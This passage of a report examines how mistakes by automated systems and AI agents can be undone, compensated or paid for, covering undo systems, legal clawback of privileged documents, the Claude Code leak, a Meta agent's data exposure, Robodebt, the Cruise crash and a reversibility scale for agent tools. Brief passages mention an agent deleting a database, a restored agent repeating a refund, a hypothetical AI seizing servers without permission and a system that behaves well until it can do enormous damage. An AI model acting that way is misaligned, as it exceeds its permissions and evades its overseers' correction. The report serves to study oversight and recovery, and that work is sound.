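Correcting only the prices is better, and the firm can do this because the log lists the 40 bookings. The compensating step in Garcia-Molina and Salem's airline example worked similarly. But the eight customers who extended their rentals would then owe $240 for something the firm had offered them for $120. Cutting their rentals back to two days might also be wrong, since some may have changed their flights or booked hotels. Neither the copy nor the log shows what they would have done at the right price. Somebody has to ask them, or the firm can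 honour the lower price at a cost of $120 each, $960 in total.

An employee can do this for eight customers in an afternoon. An agent that changes thousands of records an hour can leave far more cases than the staff can handle, and each case can affect others. For example, if one of the extended rentals used a car that another customer wanted, the firm may have turned that customer away.

### Replaying the log without the mistake

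A computer can sort out some of these dependencies automatically. *Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) describes Retro, a system that repairs a Linux computer after a break-in. Retro goes back to before the intruder's action, then repeats the later, legitimate work without the intruder's changes.

While the computer is running normally, Retro records which programs read or changed which data, and it keeps earlier versions of the files. The repair has three stages:

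1. An administrator identifies the unwanted action, and Retro restores the files that it changed to their earlier versions.
2. Retro reruns the legitimate programs that used those files afterwards, leaving out the unwanted action.
3. If a rerun produces a different result, Retro also repairs whatever depended on that result. If the result is the same, it stops there.

In one of the paper's examples, an intruder called Eve adds an account for herself to the file that lists a computer's users. An administrator later adds an account for Alice to the same file. Restoring the old file alone would remove both accounts. Retro restores the old file and then repeats the administrator's change but not Eve's, so only Eve's account is removed.

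Everyone who logs in after Eve's change also uses that file. Retro checks whether her change altered the part of the file that each login depends on, so it does not have to treat all their work as suspect. If Bob's entry is the same with or without Eve's account, Retro does not need to repeat anything Bob did.

The researchers tested Retro on ten attacks: two real ones, two they designed to be difficult and six from earlier research. It could often repair the computer without the user's help. But the recording slowed programs by 35% to 127% and produced between 4 and 150 gigabytes of logs a day. The lower figures came from a website for submitting conference papers, with the traffic of the last half hour before a deadline.

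Retro shows that a log can help restore data, but its log is much more detailed than a list of an agent's tool calls, and Retro still needs the old versions of the files. It also relies on programs behaving predictably when it reruns them. An AI agent may make different choices the second time, even in work unrelated to the mistake. Repeating the agent's recorded tool calls avoids this problem, but it works only if those calls still make sense once the mistake is undone.

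In the rental example, a system like Retro could remove the wrong prices, keep the 25 new bookings and recalculate the bills. It couldn't rerun the decisions of the eight customers who had seen the $30 price.

### Mail that somebody has already read

*Undo for Operators* (Brown and Patterson, 2003) deals with people's reactions in an email storage system. The system was designed to let the person who runs a mail server recover from mistakes, such as installing faulty software, without losing the mail that had arrived since.

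Their system logs each request from outside, such as delivering or deleting a message, before it reaches the mail server. The log therefore contains what users asked for, not what the faulty server did in response. To undo a mistake, the operator rewinds the whole mail store to an earlier state, repairs the fault, and has the system replay the requests. If a user had deleted a message, the replay deletes it again on the repaired server.

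Replaying can change data that users have already seen. Suppose a message carrying a virus arrives at 9 a.m. and Priya reads it at 10. At noon, the operator rewinds the mail store to 8 a.m., installs a virus filter and replays the morning's activity. The filter blocks the message, so it disappears from Priya's mailbox even though she has already read it.

Brown and Patterson's system looks for such inconsistencies during the replay and compensates for them, for example by leaving the user a note explaining what changed. The mail store is now correct, but Priya has still read the message, and if she acted on it or forwarded it to a friend, the note doesn't undo that. The method suits email much better than it would suit a cash machine, because people are used to emails arriving late or out of order.

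The prototype slowed the mail server only slightly, and one disk could hold days or weeks of requests. Brown and Patterson had less to record than Retro did because they logged users' requests to the mail server rather than the inner workings of every program on the computer. However, they had to define which inconsistencies mattered for email and how to explain them. A rental firm would have to do the same for bookings. It could then replay the afternoon at the right prices, have the software flag the eight extended rentals, and offer each customer a choice.

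### Agents with an undo step

Some recent systems give AI agents an undo procedure from the start. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) uses a team of agents to repair faults in cloud services. One agent detects the fault, another diagnoses it, a third tries to fix it, and an undo agent reverses the attempt if it makes things worse. The undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the most recent, until the service returns to its state before the attempt. The team can then try another fix.

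This works only because the designers forbid commands that the system can't reverse and let only one agent make changes at a time. The second rule keeps other agents from building on a change that the undo agent may have to remove. Gray hid unfinished transactions from other users for the same reason.

The researchers tested STRATUS on two sets of cloud repair problems, AIOpsLab and ITBench. It succeeded at least 1.5 times as often as the best earlier agents. Undoing failed fixes limited the damage they did and also helped STRATUS find working ones, because each new attempt started with only the original fault.

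These were test systems, though, with no customers making bookings while the agents worked. STRATUS also undoes an attempt when checks show that the service has got worse. An agent that mistakenly halved 40 prices would leave the service running normally, so a health check would not trigger an undo.

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) tries to catch mistakes of this kind. It applies sagas to plans that several AI agents carry out together, and it has separate agents check the results because a language model is often poor at finding errors in its own work. The checking agents can flag a step that ran without an error but broke one of the user's requirements, such as a budget.

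The tests of SagaLLM used planning problems, such as organizing a Thanksgiving dinner when one guest's flight is late. The agents had to revise the plan without forgetting who was collecting whom or how long the turkey needed in the oven. SagaLLM kept track of such requirements better than language models working alone. But a planning test can't show how well the compensating steps work in practice, because no real airline has to accept a cancellation or refund a fare.

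### What a restored agent has forgotten

When a Replit user rolls back an app, the agent's memory returns to the chosen checkpoint along with the code and the data, according to Soto. An agent that has deleted a database then has no memory of doing so and could repeat the mistake. The rollback also discards the later conversation, so a user who wants evidence of what went wrong needs to save it elsewhere first.

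A restored agent can also use the same permission twice, as *ACRFence* describes. Suppose a manager gives an agent one-time approval to refund $500 to a customer. The agent pays the refund, and an operator then restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the payment. Its restored memory has no record of using the approval, so it could pay the refund again.

ACRFence keeps a record of irreversible actions outside the checkpoint, where a restoration can't erase it. When a restored agent makes a request, the software compares it with that record, because the outside service may not recognise a reworded request as a duplicate. If the agent first asked to "refund order 118" and now asks to "return $500 for order 118", the software gives it the receipt for the first refund and sends no more money.

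## Disclosures and what can be done after them

Nobody can fully restore a secret once an outsider has seen it. Deleting the original doesn't erase what readers remember or any copies or screenshots they have made.

Wrongly granting access is much harder to undo than wrongly removing it. An administrator can give back access that an agent has wrongly removed. If the agent wrongly adds forty employees to a shared folder, the administrator can remove them just as quickly but can't take back what they read in the meantime.

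### Four ways to limit the harm

After a disclosure, it may still be possible to make the secret worthless, forbid people to use it, slow its spread, or pay the people it harms. The options depend on the kind of information:

| Leaked information | Make it worthless | Forbid its use | Slow its spread | Pay the victim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access key | Yes, often within minutes | Thieves ignore bans | Unnecessary once the key has changed | For losses before the change |
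| Letter from a lawyer | No | Yes, in court | Only before publication | Seldom the aim |
| Source code | Partly, as new versions replace it | Copyright law may help | Yes, through takedown requests | A copier may owe damages |
| Medical record | No | Partly, through privacy and discrimination law | Yes, if few people have it | Yes, but money can't restore privacy |

A leaked access key is the easiest disclosure to remedy, because the key is useful only while the service accepts it. The owner creates a new key, gives it to the programs that need it, and tells the service to reject the old one.

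Suppose an AI agent posts the key to a customer database in a public chat at 2:00 p.m., and the firm cancels the key at 2:20. Nobody can use it after that, but someone may have downloaded the customers' records in those 20 minutes. The firm has to check the database's own log to find out. It should also be careful about sharing the agent's log, since a full record of tool calls may contain other keys.

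Publication can also make some secrets worthless. If a company accidentally tells one investor its quarterly results, it can remove that investor's advantage by announcing them to everyone.

A patient's medical history can't be replaced once it has been disclosed. If a hospital emails a psychiatric record to the wrong clinic, the clinic can delete it and promise not to share it, which may prevent most of the harm. If the record reaches the open internet, the hospital can only ask websites one by one to remove it. A law may forbid employers to reject applicants because of an illness, but a rejected applicant would have to prove that the employer knew about the illness and acted on it. Damages can cover lost wages or counselling.

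### Returning privileged documents

American courts regularly forbid one side in a lawsuit to use a document that it has already read. Before trial, the two sides have to exchange relevant documents in a process called discovery. They can hold back confidential communications with their lawyers, which are protected by attorney-client privilege, and material they prepared for the lawsuit. A large case can involve millions of documents, and lawyers sometimes hand over a privileged one by accident, which they can then try to claw back.

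The federal courts' *Rule 26. Duty to Disclose; General Provisions Governing Discovery* sets out the procedure for privileged documents disclosed by mistake. The side that made the mistake tells the recipients that the document is privileged and explains why. The recipients must promptly return, destroy or lock away the document and any copies. They must not use or disclose it until the dispute over privilege is resolved, and they must try to retrieve it from anyone they have given it to. A recipient who doubts the claim can submit the document to the judge under seal, meaning out of public view, and ask for a ruling.

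The judge then decides whether the accident has cost the owner its privilege, which lawyers call a waiver. Courts used to disagree about this, according to an explanatory note in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Federal Rules of Evidence* (2023). A few held that any accidental disclosure was a waiver, and a few that only a deliberate one was. Most asked how careless the owner had been. In 2008 Congress chose this middle position in Rule 502(b). Under the rule, a disclosure in a federal case or to a federal agency does not waive the privilege if:

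1. the disclosure was inadvertent;
2. the owner took reasonable steps to prevent it;
3. the owner promptly took reasonable steps to correct it.

The owner doesn't have to recheck everything it has handed over, but it must follow up any obvious sign of a mistake. An owner who fails the test loses protection only for what it disclosed, and never has to hand over other privileged documents on the same subject because of an accidental disclosure.

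### A letter that everyone had read

On 23 April 2025, US government lawyers uploaded the wrong file to a court's public website. They were defending Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy's attempt to end New York City's congestion charge. The file was an 11-page letter to Duffy's department, warning that judges were very unlikely to accept his arguments.

The lawyers phoned the court clerk within about 15 minutes and emailed the other side's lawyers, asking them to delete the letter. But newspapers and television stations soon quoted it, and many linked to it or published it in full.

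In *Metropolitan Transportation Authority v. Duffy*, Judge Lewis Liman (2025) ruled that the letter was still privileged and that the other side could not use it in the case. He found that the lawyers had taken reasonable care to limit who saw the letter, had made an honest mistake during a late-night filing, and had reacted about as quickly as they could. He also found that the ban was not unfair to their opponents, who had never been entitled to the letter and had already filed their opening arguments without it.

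But Liman refused to hide the letter from the public again. "The Court has no means to restore the Letter's secrecy," he wrote. Sealing it would only have stopped people from checking the press reports against the original. He noted that sealing can still work if nobody has publicised the document.

The government couldn't easily find out who had opened the letter, either. It said it would have had to subpoena PACER, the federal courts' online records system. Even with a list of names, it could only have asked those people to delete their copies, and the press is generally free to publish what it has lawfully obtained.

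A ban on use also has limits inside the courtroom. Suppose a privileged email mentions that a car's brakes failed in test 14. The opposing lawyer has to return the email, but she now knows about the test, which the privilege doesn't cover. If she later asks for the records of all the brake tests, as a careful lawyer might have done anyway, it would be hard to prove that the email gave her the idea.

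Liman used an older test that weighs four factors against each other: the precautions, the speed of the correction, the extent of the disclosure, and fairness. Rule 502(b) would probably have led to the same result, because he found the disclosure inadvertent, the precautions reasonable and the correction prompt. The difference matters when an owner reacts quickly to a careless mistake, because the quick reaction might have made up for the carelessness under the older test but can't under Rule 502(b).

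### Arena's 5,400 documents

The investment firm Arena accused a borrower, Max McDermott, of misusing a $10 million loan. In December 2024, it voluntarily gave prosecutors about 22,000 documents. After charging McDermott, the prosecutors passed the documents on to him, as the rules of criminal procedure require. In February 2026, they told Arena that McDermott wanted to use 11 of them in another lawsuit, and Arena discovered that some of the documents it had handed over were privileged. It sent a clawback letter within 24 hours and eventually identified more than 5,400 privileged documents.

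In *United States v. McDermott*, Judge Arun Subramanian ruled in August 2026 that Arena had lost its privilege over all of the documents. Arena's lawyers had told a contractor to mark a document as not privileged if it contained both a term suggesting privilege and any of seven names or terms, including "McDermott". They wanted to pick out Arena's emails to McDermott and his lawyers, which Arena had no reason to withhold, but the instruction also picked out Arena's emails to its own lawyers about McDermott. The contractor could have avoided many of these errors by searching only the address fields.

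One of Arena's lawyers asked for a sample of 50 documents to check. About 24% of the documents were privileged, so a random sample of 50 should have contained about 12. The chance of it containing none is roughly one in a million. Subramanian concluded that the lawyer either had not checked the sample or lacked proper training or supervision. He compared Arena to a skydiver who checks the weather and puts on a helmet but never makes sure there is a parachute in the pack. Arena had no deadline, so it could have taken more time.

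### An order made in advance

Rule 502(d) lets a federal judge remove most of this risk in advance by ordering that disclosures in the case will not waive privilege, however careless they are. The order also binds other federal and state courts, unlike a private agreement, which binds only the people who made it.

eDiscovery Today's *Two out of Three Clawback Requests Granted for Amazon* (2025) describes how such an order helped Amazon in September 2025, in an antitrust case brought by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The order covered disclosures that were "inadvertent or otherwise" and stated that Rule 502(b) did not apply. Judge John Chun therefore let Amazon take back documents it had deliberately handed over after a second review. He also let it take back two documents the FTC's lawyers had already used to question witnesses. Amazon had objected within three and a half hours, before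 the questioning ended.

Chun refused Amazon's request for the return of documents it had given the FTC during an earlier investigation. The order did not clearly extend to them, and Amazon had not shown that it handed them over by accident. He had also ruled against Amazon in another case that April, according to King & Spalding's *Washington District Court Limits Litigants’ Ability to Claw Back Privileged Documents* (2025). The two sides had agreed that accidental disclosures would not waive privilege, but Chun still applied Rule 502(b).

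### The Claude Code leak

Anthropic had much less control over the people who read its source code in spring 2026. It distributes Claude Code, its coding agent, through npm, a public registry from which programmers download software. The published code is normally hard for people to read, but at the end of March Anthropic accidentally included a source map, a debugging file that helps programmers trace such code back to the original.

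Trend Micro, a security company, attributes the leak to a packaging error. The software Anthropic used to build the program creates source maps by default, and Anthropic's list of files to exclude didn't cover them. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), the source map pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 files on Anthropic's cloud storage. The Deep Dive's *Anthropic Suffers Two Data Exposures in Five Days* reports that a nearly identical mistake exposed an earlier version of Claude Code in February 2025.

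The researcher Chaofan Shou quickly noticed the file and published the code on X. Within hours, others had copied it across GitHub, a website where programmers share code. *Inside Claude Code* reports that they had made more than 40,000 forks, or personal copies, by the time Anthropic removed the package.

Anthropic then sent GitHub takedown requests under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which lets copyright owners have material removed from websites without going to court. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) explains that the requests disabled about 8,100 repositories (project folders), many of which were legitimate copies of code that Anthropic had published on purpose. Within hours, Anthropic narrowed its request to one repository and 96 forks (copies), which allowed the others to return.

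The number in Jenkins's title must refer to repositories, not notices, because GitHub received only 2,661 such notices in all of 2025. If the figure of 40,000 forks is right, the narrowed request covered a tiny fraction of them. Even an accurate request would probably have been too slow. When a copyright owner asks for specific changes to a repository, GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* gives the user about one business day to make them, and people had copied Claude Code thousands of times within hours.

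The Korean developer Sigrid Jin used OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, to rewrite the core of Claude Code in another programming language overnight. The result, Claw-Code, received 100,000 bookmarks on GitHub, where it was also still online on 30 April.

Anthropic might be able to have Claw-Code removed too, but no court has tested this. Jenkins thinks Claw-Code is probably a derivative work, which normally needs the original owner's permission. But Claude Code reportedly wrote about 90% of its own code, and American copyright law doesn't protect work that a machine created on its own. Anthropic would have to show that people contributed enough to the code for copyright to cover it.

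New versions will gradually make the leaked code outdated, but neither they nor takedowns can remove what competitors learned about Anthropic's plans. The code contained dozens of unreleased features, including an assistant that keeps working while the user is away.

Anthropic said that the leak exposed no customer data or credentials, so it gave users no reason to change their passwords. A separate problem at about the same time involved a compromised version of axios, a programming library unrelated to the news site of the same name. The Deep Dive advised anyone who might have installed that version to replace all their credentials and treat any affected computer as unsafe. Replacing the credentials would at least make any stolen ones useless.

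### Two hours inside Meta

In March 2026, Meta confirmed that an AI agent's bad advice had exposed sensitive company and user data to its own employees. *Meta AI agent’s instruction causes large sensitive data leak to employees* (Down, 2026) reports that an employee had asked for guidance, and that an engineer then took the steps the agent suggested, which made a large amount of data visible to staff who weren't normally allowed to see it. The exposure lasted about two hours and set off a "Sev 1" alert, according to *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026).

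The OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026) includes an AI-generated summary that says the agent "acted without approval". This could suggest that the agent changed the permissions itself, but Down and Knowles both describe an engineer following its instructions. An approval step might not have helped, since a person had already decided to carry out the advice.

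Meta said the data did not leak outside the company. The agent's log could show only the question and the advice, not which employees had looked at the data. A record of permission changes could show when the exposure began and ended, and who could have opened the data in between. Investigators could find out who did open it only from the systems that held the data, and only if those systems recorded every read as well as every change.

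With such a record, a company can ask each reader to delete any copies and can discipline employees who misuse what they saw. This gives it far more control over readers than Anthropic had over strangers on GitHub. Without the record, it has to treat everyone who had access as a possible reader. Even the best record would not show an employee who photographed the screen or looked at it over a colleague's shoulder.

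## Physical harm and death: Robodebt and the Cruise crash

Injuries and deaths are what Gray called real actions, which nobody can undo. Records can only help victims claim money and help protect other people from the same harm. Two automated systems with detailed records caused harm of this kind. Robodebt, an Australian government scheme, billed people for debts they didn't owe, and a Cruise driverless taxi dragged a woman along a street in San Francisco.

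### How averaging created false debts

From July 2015 to November 2019, the Australian government used an automated process, now known as Robodebt, to look for people it had overpaid in welfare benefits. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office's income figures often covered a whole year. The system divided the total evenly between the fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported. The government billed anyone who couldn't explain a difference.

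Suppose Mia earned $15,600 in ten fortnights of full-time work, then earned nothing for 16 fortnights and correctly claimed a benefit. Averaging her income over the year gives $600 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100, the system calculates that she received $250 too much in each of the 16 fortnights and bills her $4,000. She owes nothing, but has to find her old payslips to prove it. The scheme looked back as far as the 2010–11 financial year, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023.

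The government had good reason to expect such errors. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes a 2014 internal analysis in which just over 95% of debts based on averaging differed from the amounts that staff calculated by hand. A government lawyer warned the same year that such debts might be unlawful.

The government claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021). It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, partly by withholding benefits and tax refunds and by hiring private debt collectors.

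### What the refunds restored

The money was the easy part to reverse, because the government knew whom it had billed and how much each person had paid, and unlike Ben or Madoff's customers, it could always afford to repay. It stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019 and cancelled the debts in 2020. By the time it settled a class action late that year, it had refunded $707.9 million, or 94% of what it had taken, though someone who paid in 2015 could have waited five years for the refund.

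Under the settlement, the government also paid $112 million, mainly to compensate people for the time they had gone without their money. After $8.4 million in legal costs, this came to roughly $260 for each of the 394,000 people entitled to a share. People who had received a false bill but never paid it got nothing from this fund, and the judge, Bernard Murphy, thought their claims for distress were weak.

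If Mia had sold her car to pay the $4,000 and then lost a job she could reach only by car, the refund would have returned the $4,000 but not the job. The government's payment records would not have included the job loss.

### The deaths

Two mothers told the Royal Commission how Robodebt had contributed to their sons' suicides. The Commission also knew of a third death that appeared to result from a letter sent in 2017, and it was "confident that these were not the only tragedies of the kind", the BBC's *Robodebt* reports.

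One of the men was Rhys Cauzzo. In September 2015, the department that ran the scheme learned that he had anxiety and depression and had reported suicidal thoughts. Staff should have added a warning to his file, but the department's internal investigation after his death missed this. The Commission found that two senior officials were mainly concerned with distancing his death from the scheme. By July 2017 the minister, Alan Tudge, knew of at least two suicides in which relatives blamed Robodebt, but he did not order a full review, and the scheme ran for two more years.

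Nobody knows how many people died because of Robodebt. In *No evidence to show Robodebt caused more than 2,000 deaths*, McCutchan traces the figure of 2,030 often given on social media to a count of everyone who died, from any cause, after receiving one of 925,000 letters about their income. The department didn't record causes of death. The Commission doubted that anyone could reliably collect such information, since a record of a letter and a later death doesn't show whether the letter led to the death.

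### The second settlement

The inquiry also uncovered records of what officials had known. In 2021 Murphy saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials knew the scheme was unlawful, and he thought a blunder was more likely than a conspiracy. The Commission later published the early legal warnings and found that officials had misled the cabinet. The victims' lawyers used this evidence to challenge the first settlement, and in September 2025 the government agreed to a new one, again without admitting liability.

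The new settlement provides $475 million in compensation, more than four times the first payment, plus up to $73.5 million for legal and administrative costs. Garbutt-Young reports in *Australia's biggest class action settlement approved* that about 125,000 people registered in time. After a $35 million commission for the company that financed the case, the compensation averages around $3,500 per person.

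The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) sets out what people could claim. Those who had paid a false debt could choose a fixed sum, expected to be between $750 and $1,750. Anyone seeking more needs an individual assessment and has to show that the debt contributed to the harm. Together, the refunds and the two settlements cover the following:

| Harm | Remedy | When |
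|---|---|---|
| Money taken for a false debt | Refund | Mostly by late 2020 |
| False debt not yet paid | Cancellation | 2020 |
| Time without the money | Share of $112 million | 2022 |
| Distress caused by a financial loss | Up to $20,000 | From mid-2028 if individually assessed |
| Physical or psychiatric injury | Up to $50,000 | From mid-2028 |
| Death | Funeral costs and the dead person's own claims, paid to the estate | From mid-2028 |

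Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* lists the dates for individual payments. On those dates, someone who became ill over a bill in 2016 will have waited about 12 years to be paid.

Close relatives of someone who died can also claim if the death contributed to a recognised psychiatric illness of their own, but not for grief alone. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Judge Beach (2026) approved the settlement in June 2026, called the suffering "immeasurable and ongoing" and said that no sum of money could be adequate.

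### The Cruise crash

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked but still hit her before it stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet.

The car had recorded all of this. Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired to find the cause, concluded that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. After a side impact, the car was supposed to move out of traffic. The woman's legs were in view of one of the car's cameras throughout, and the software briefly detected them but didn't identify them as part of a person. Koopman (2024), an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, bases his analysis on this review and on an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel.

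By the next morning, Cruise's leaders and more than 100 other employees knew about the dragging, according to Luu's notes on the law firm's report. They planned to tell regulators by playing them the full video. But Electrek's *Here's what happened at Cruise after the pedestrian dragging incident* (2024) reports that regulators received only part of the 45-second recording because of connection problems. Cruise's staff didn't describe the missing part aloud. Cruise's first public account also left out the dragging and focused on the human driver, according to OPB's *GM's driverless car company Cruise is under investigation by several agencies* (2024).

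California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it said Cruise had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Cruise did mention the dragging in a report it sent to the federal road safety regulator after 30 days. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and a misunderstanding of what the company owed the public. The law scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that the firm's clients included both Cruise and General Motors, and that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

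In November 2023, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a similar collision. The recording was useful for preventing the same fault from injuring someone else, and it also gave the woman evidence. Fortune reported in May 2024 that Cruise had agreed to pay her between $8 million and $12 million.

Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and cut 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Two federal penalties in 2024, of $1.5 million and $500,000, were for incomplete or false reports to the regulator, not for the injury. Although it could not have helped the woman, an honest account on the first morning would have avoided much of the damage to the company.

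### Money in place of restoration

When a court can't restore what someone has lost, it usually orders the person responsible to pay damages. The aim is to put the victim in the position they would have been in without the wrong, as far as money can. Medical bills and lost wages are fairly easy to add up. If an accident costs a nurse $200,000 in treatment and ten years' pay at $60,000 a year, those losses come to $800,000. Pain and the loss of the use of a leg have no market price, so a judge or jury has to set an amount, or the parties have to negotiate a limit, such as Robodebt's $50,000. Nobody can compensate a person who has died, so the money goes to the estate or to relatives.

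Damages are also meant to make people more careful. Someone who expects to pay for every accident has a reason to take precautions that cost less than the harm they prevent. This argument works better for a taxi company than for Robodebt, where taxpayers fund the compensation rather than the officials who designed the scheme.

It also assumes that the injurer can pay. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the economist Steven Shavell considers someone with $30,000 who could cause $100,000 of harm. Since nobody can collect more than $30,000, the extra $70,000 of liability does not affect the injurer's decisions.

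Suppose this person runs a workshop with a 10% chance of a serious accident, and could cut it to 4% by spending $2,500 worth of time on safety. Under strict liability, the owner pays for any accident. Under a negligence rule, the owner pays only if they failed to take reasonable care, which here means doing the safety work.

| | Without the safety work | With it | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm to victims | $10,000 | $4,000 | $6,000 |
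| Owner's average payment, strict liability | $3,000 | $1,200 | $1,800 |
| Owner's average payment, negligence | $3,000 | $0 | $3,000 |

The safety work is worthwhile because it costs $2,500 and prevents $6,000 of harm. Under strict liability it saves the owner only $1,800, so the owner skips it. The negligence rule works better here because an owner who does the work is not liable. But if the owner had only $20,000, the work would save just $2,000 under the negligence rule, and the owner would skip it under either rule.

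The owner also has little reason to buy insurance, since seven-tenths of the premium would pay for harm that would otherwise fall on the victims. A government can make insurance compulsory. If the insurer can check the safety work, it will charge careful owners less, so the owner will do the work. If it can't, compulsory insurance can make matters worse, because the owner no longer risks even the $30,000.

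Governments can also require anyone doing dangerous work to have enough money to pay for an accident. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance as solutions to the judgment-proof problem*, warns that this can shut out people whose work is worth the risk. Governments can instead regulate safety directly, or make a richer party liable, such as a parent company. Cruise's owner, General Motors, could easily afford to compensate one pedestrian. Shavell describes a company that couldn't pay, an electricity firm with $100 million in assets and a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses.

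### Charging for near misses

Some disasters would be too large for any company or insurer to pay for, and the worst might leave no courts and nobody to sue. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues that such disasters account for most of the expected harm from AI. The threat of damages therefore gives developers too little reason to be careful.

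Weil would have courts collect some of the money early. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that a court can still compensate, and that harm reveals a risk of something much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the risk. American courts now mostly reserve punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's actual loss, for malicious or reckless conduct.

In a simplified example, releasing an AI system carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster costing $10 trillion, so the expected harm is $1 billion. The release also carries a 10% chance of a smaller accident with the same cause, in which the system takes over servers without permission and does $10 million of damage. After the smaller accident, a court applying Weil's rule would order the developer to pay the $10 million plus $10 billion in punitive damages. Since that accident has a 10% chance of happening, the developer's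 expected punitive damages before the release would be $1 billion, equal to the expected harm from the disaster.

The Cruise crash would not have led to such a payment, even though the fault could have injured other pedestrians. Cruise and its parent could have paid for those injuries through ordinary damages.

According to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*, Weil would also make developers strictly liable and require them to carry more insurance as their systems' dangerous capabilities grow. In a commentary for the research institute LawAI, he answers critics who think tort law, the law of compensation for wrongs, can't deal with very large harms. He agrees that existing law can't, but thinks modest changes could fix this.

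The changes may be too large to call modest. In the example, the punitive damages are a thousand times the actual loss, while the US Supreme Court suggested in 2003 that few awards of ten times the loss or more would be constitutional. A trial court would also have to estimate the probability of a disaster that has never happened. If one expert put it at 1 in 1,000 and another at 1 in a million, the punitive damages would be $100 billion under the first estimate and $100 million under the second. Each side would have a strong incentive to hire an expert whose estimate favored it.

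Even an accurate estimate might lead to damages the developer couldn't pay. If the chance of the smaller accident were 1% instead of 10%, the punitive damages would have to be $100 billion to have the same effect. A developer worth $20 billion would treat that as $20 billion, just as Shavell's injurer treats $100,000 as $30,000. Compulsory insurance would help only up to the amount insurers were willing to cover.

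A developer might also prevent the small accidents without making the disaster any less likely, for example by blocking access to the particular servers involved and leaving the system's underlying behaviour alone. Weil accepts that this could happen, and wants courts to charge developers the most for the kinds of accident that are best prevented by measures that also reduce the larger risk. The principle is sensible, but a court would have to judge how a safety measure would affect two different risks, one of which it can't observe.

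Companies would also have a strong reason to hide near misses. Cruise's staff failed to tell regulators plainly about an injury that happened in public and that more than 100 colleagues knew about. A developer facing a $10 billion penalty could have an accident recorded only in its own logs, which would be easier to hide.

Weil's most important concession in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* is that his proposal would do little if disasters came without smaller accidents first. An AI system that behaved well until it could do enormous damage would give nobody a reason to sue beforehand. Delay could also weaken the proposal. The Robodebt claims will take more than a decade to settle, and a developer that expects to build much more powerful systems within a year or two may not worry about a judgment that far away.

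## Sorting AI agents' actions by whether they can be undone

A company can't have a person approve everything its AI agents do, so it has to decide in advance which actions they may take alone. Waghmare and Sufi suggest basing this decision on how well the company could recover from a mistake. They turn their conditions for exact restoration into five classes, each with a default rule for the agent:

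| Class | What recovery takes | Default rule | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because the action changes nothing outside the agent | Act freely | 333 |
| R1, restorable | Writing back a saved copy of the earlier state before any outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | 31 |
| R2, compensable | A further action that gives an acceptable result at a known, limited cost | Ask, or stay within an approved budget | 18 |
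| R3, hard to recover | Another person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask every time | 39 |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works, for example because the action disclosed a secret or destroyed the only copy | Never act alone | 115 |

The last column counts the 536 tools that Waghmare and Sufi have rated so far. The tools come from 20 servers that connect agents to other software through a standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Most of the tools only read data. Of the 203 that change something, 115 (57%) are in the irreversible class.

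That share is high partly because the ratings are cautious. Each tool is classed by the most serious thing it can do, and the software treats any tool it doesn't recognise as irreversible. Extra rules lower the class for particular safe uses, but only when there is good evidence. Starting with SELECT, the usual word for reading data, isn't enough for a database command to count as harmless, because the command can call a function that changes something.

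Any message meant for outsiders is irreversible, even if the sender can delete it later. If a tool sends a notification only as a side effect, such as alerting guests when it moves a meeting, the tool's class depends on the change and not on the notification.

### A reviewer's ratings

Waghmare and Sufi drafted the ratings with help from AI. Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. His ratings matched the registry's for 75 tools (51%). He put 67 tools in a less reversible class than the registry had, and six in a more reversible one.

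The check was even less independent than this suggests. Sufi co-wrote the paper, and for 139 of the tools, he approved batches of ratings proposed by an AI system.

Most of the disagreement was over the middle of the scale. Sufi agreed with 58 of the 68 ratings at the two ends, R0 and R4, but with only 17 of the 80 in between. The sample included every tool in the small R1 and R2 classes, which lowered the overall agreement rate. Weighting each class by its size in the registry would raise the rate to about 74%.

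The middle classes matter most for deciding what an agent may do alone. The registry lists 31 tools as restorable, so by default an agent could use them and tell someone afterwards. Sufi agreed with only one of those 31 ratings. The disagreements came from different assumptions about who would carry out the recovery, whether an outsider might have seen the change, and whether to allow for failures. A company would have to settle those questions for its own systems before relying on the restorable class.

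### Restoring a file over someone's later work

The paper also tests whether some of the recovery methods work. In one set of experiments, an agent edits a text file and a colleague may edit it afterwards. The researchers tried three ways of undoing the agent's edit:

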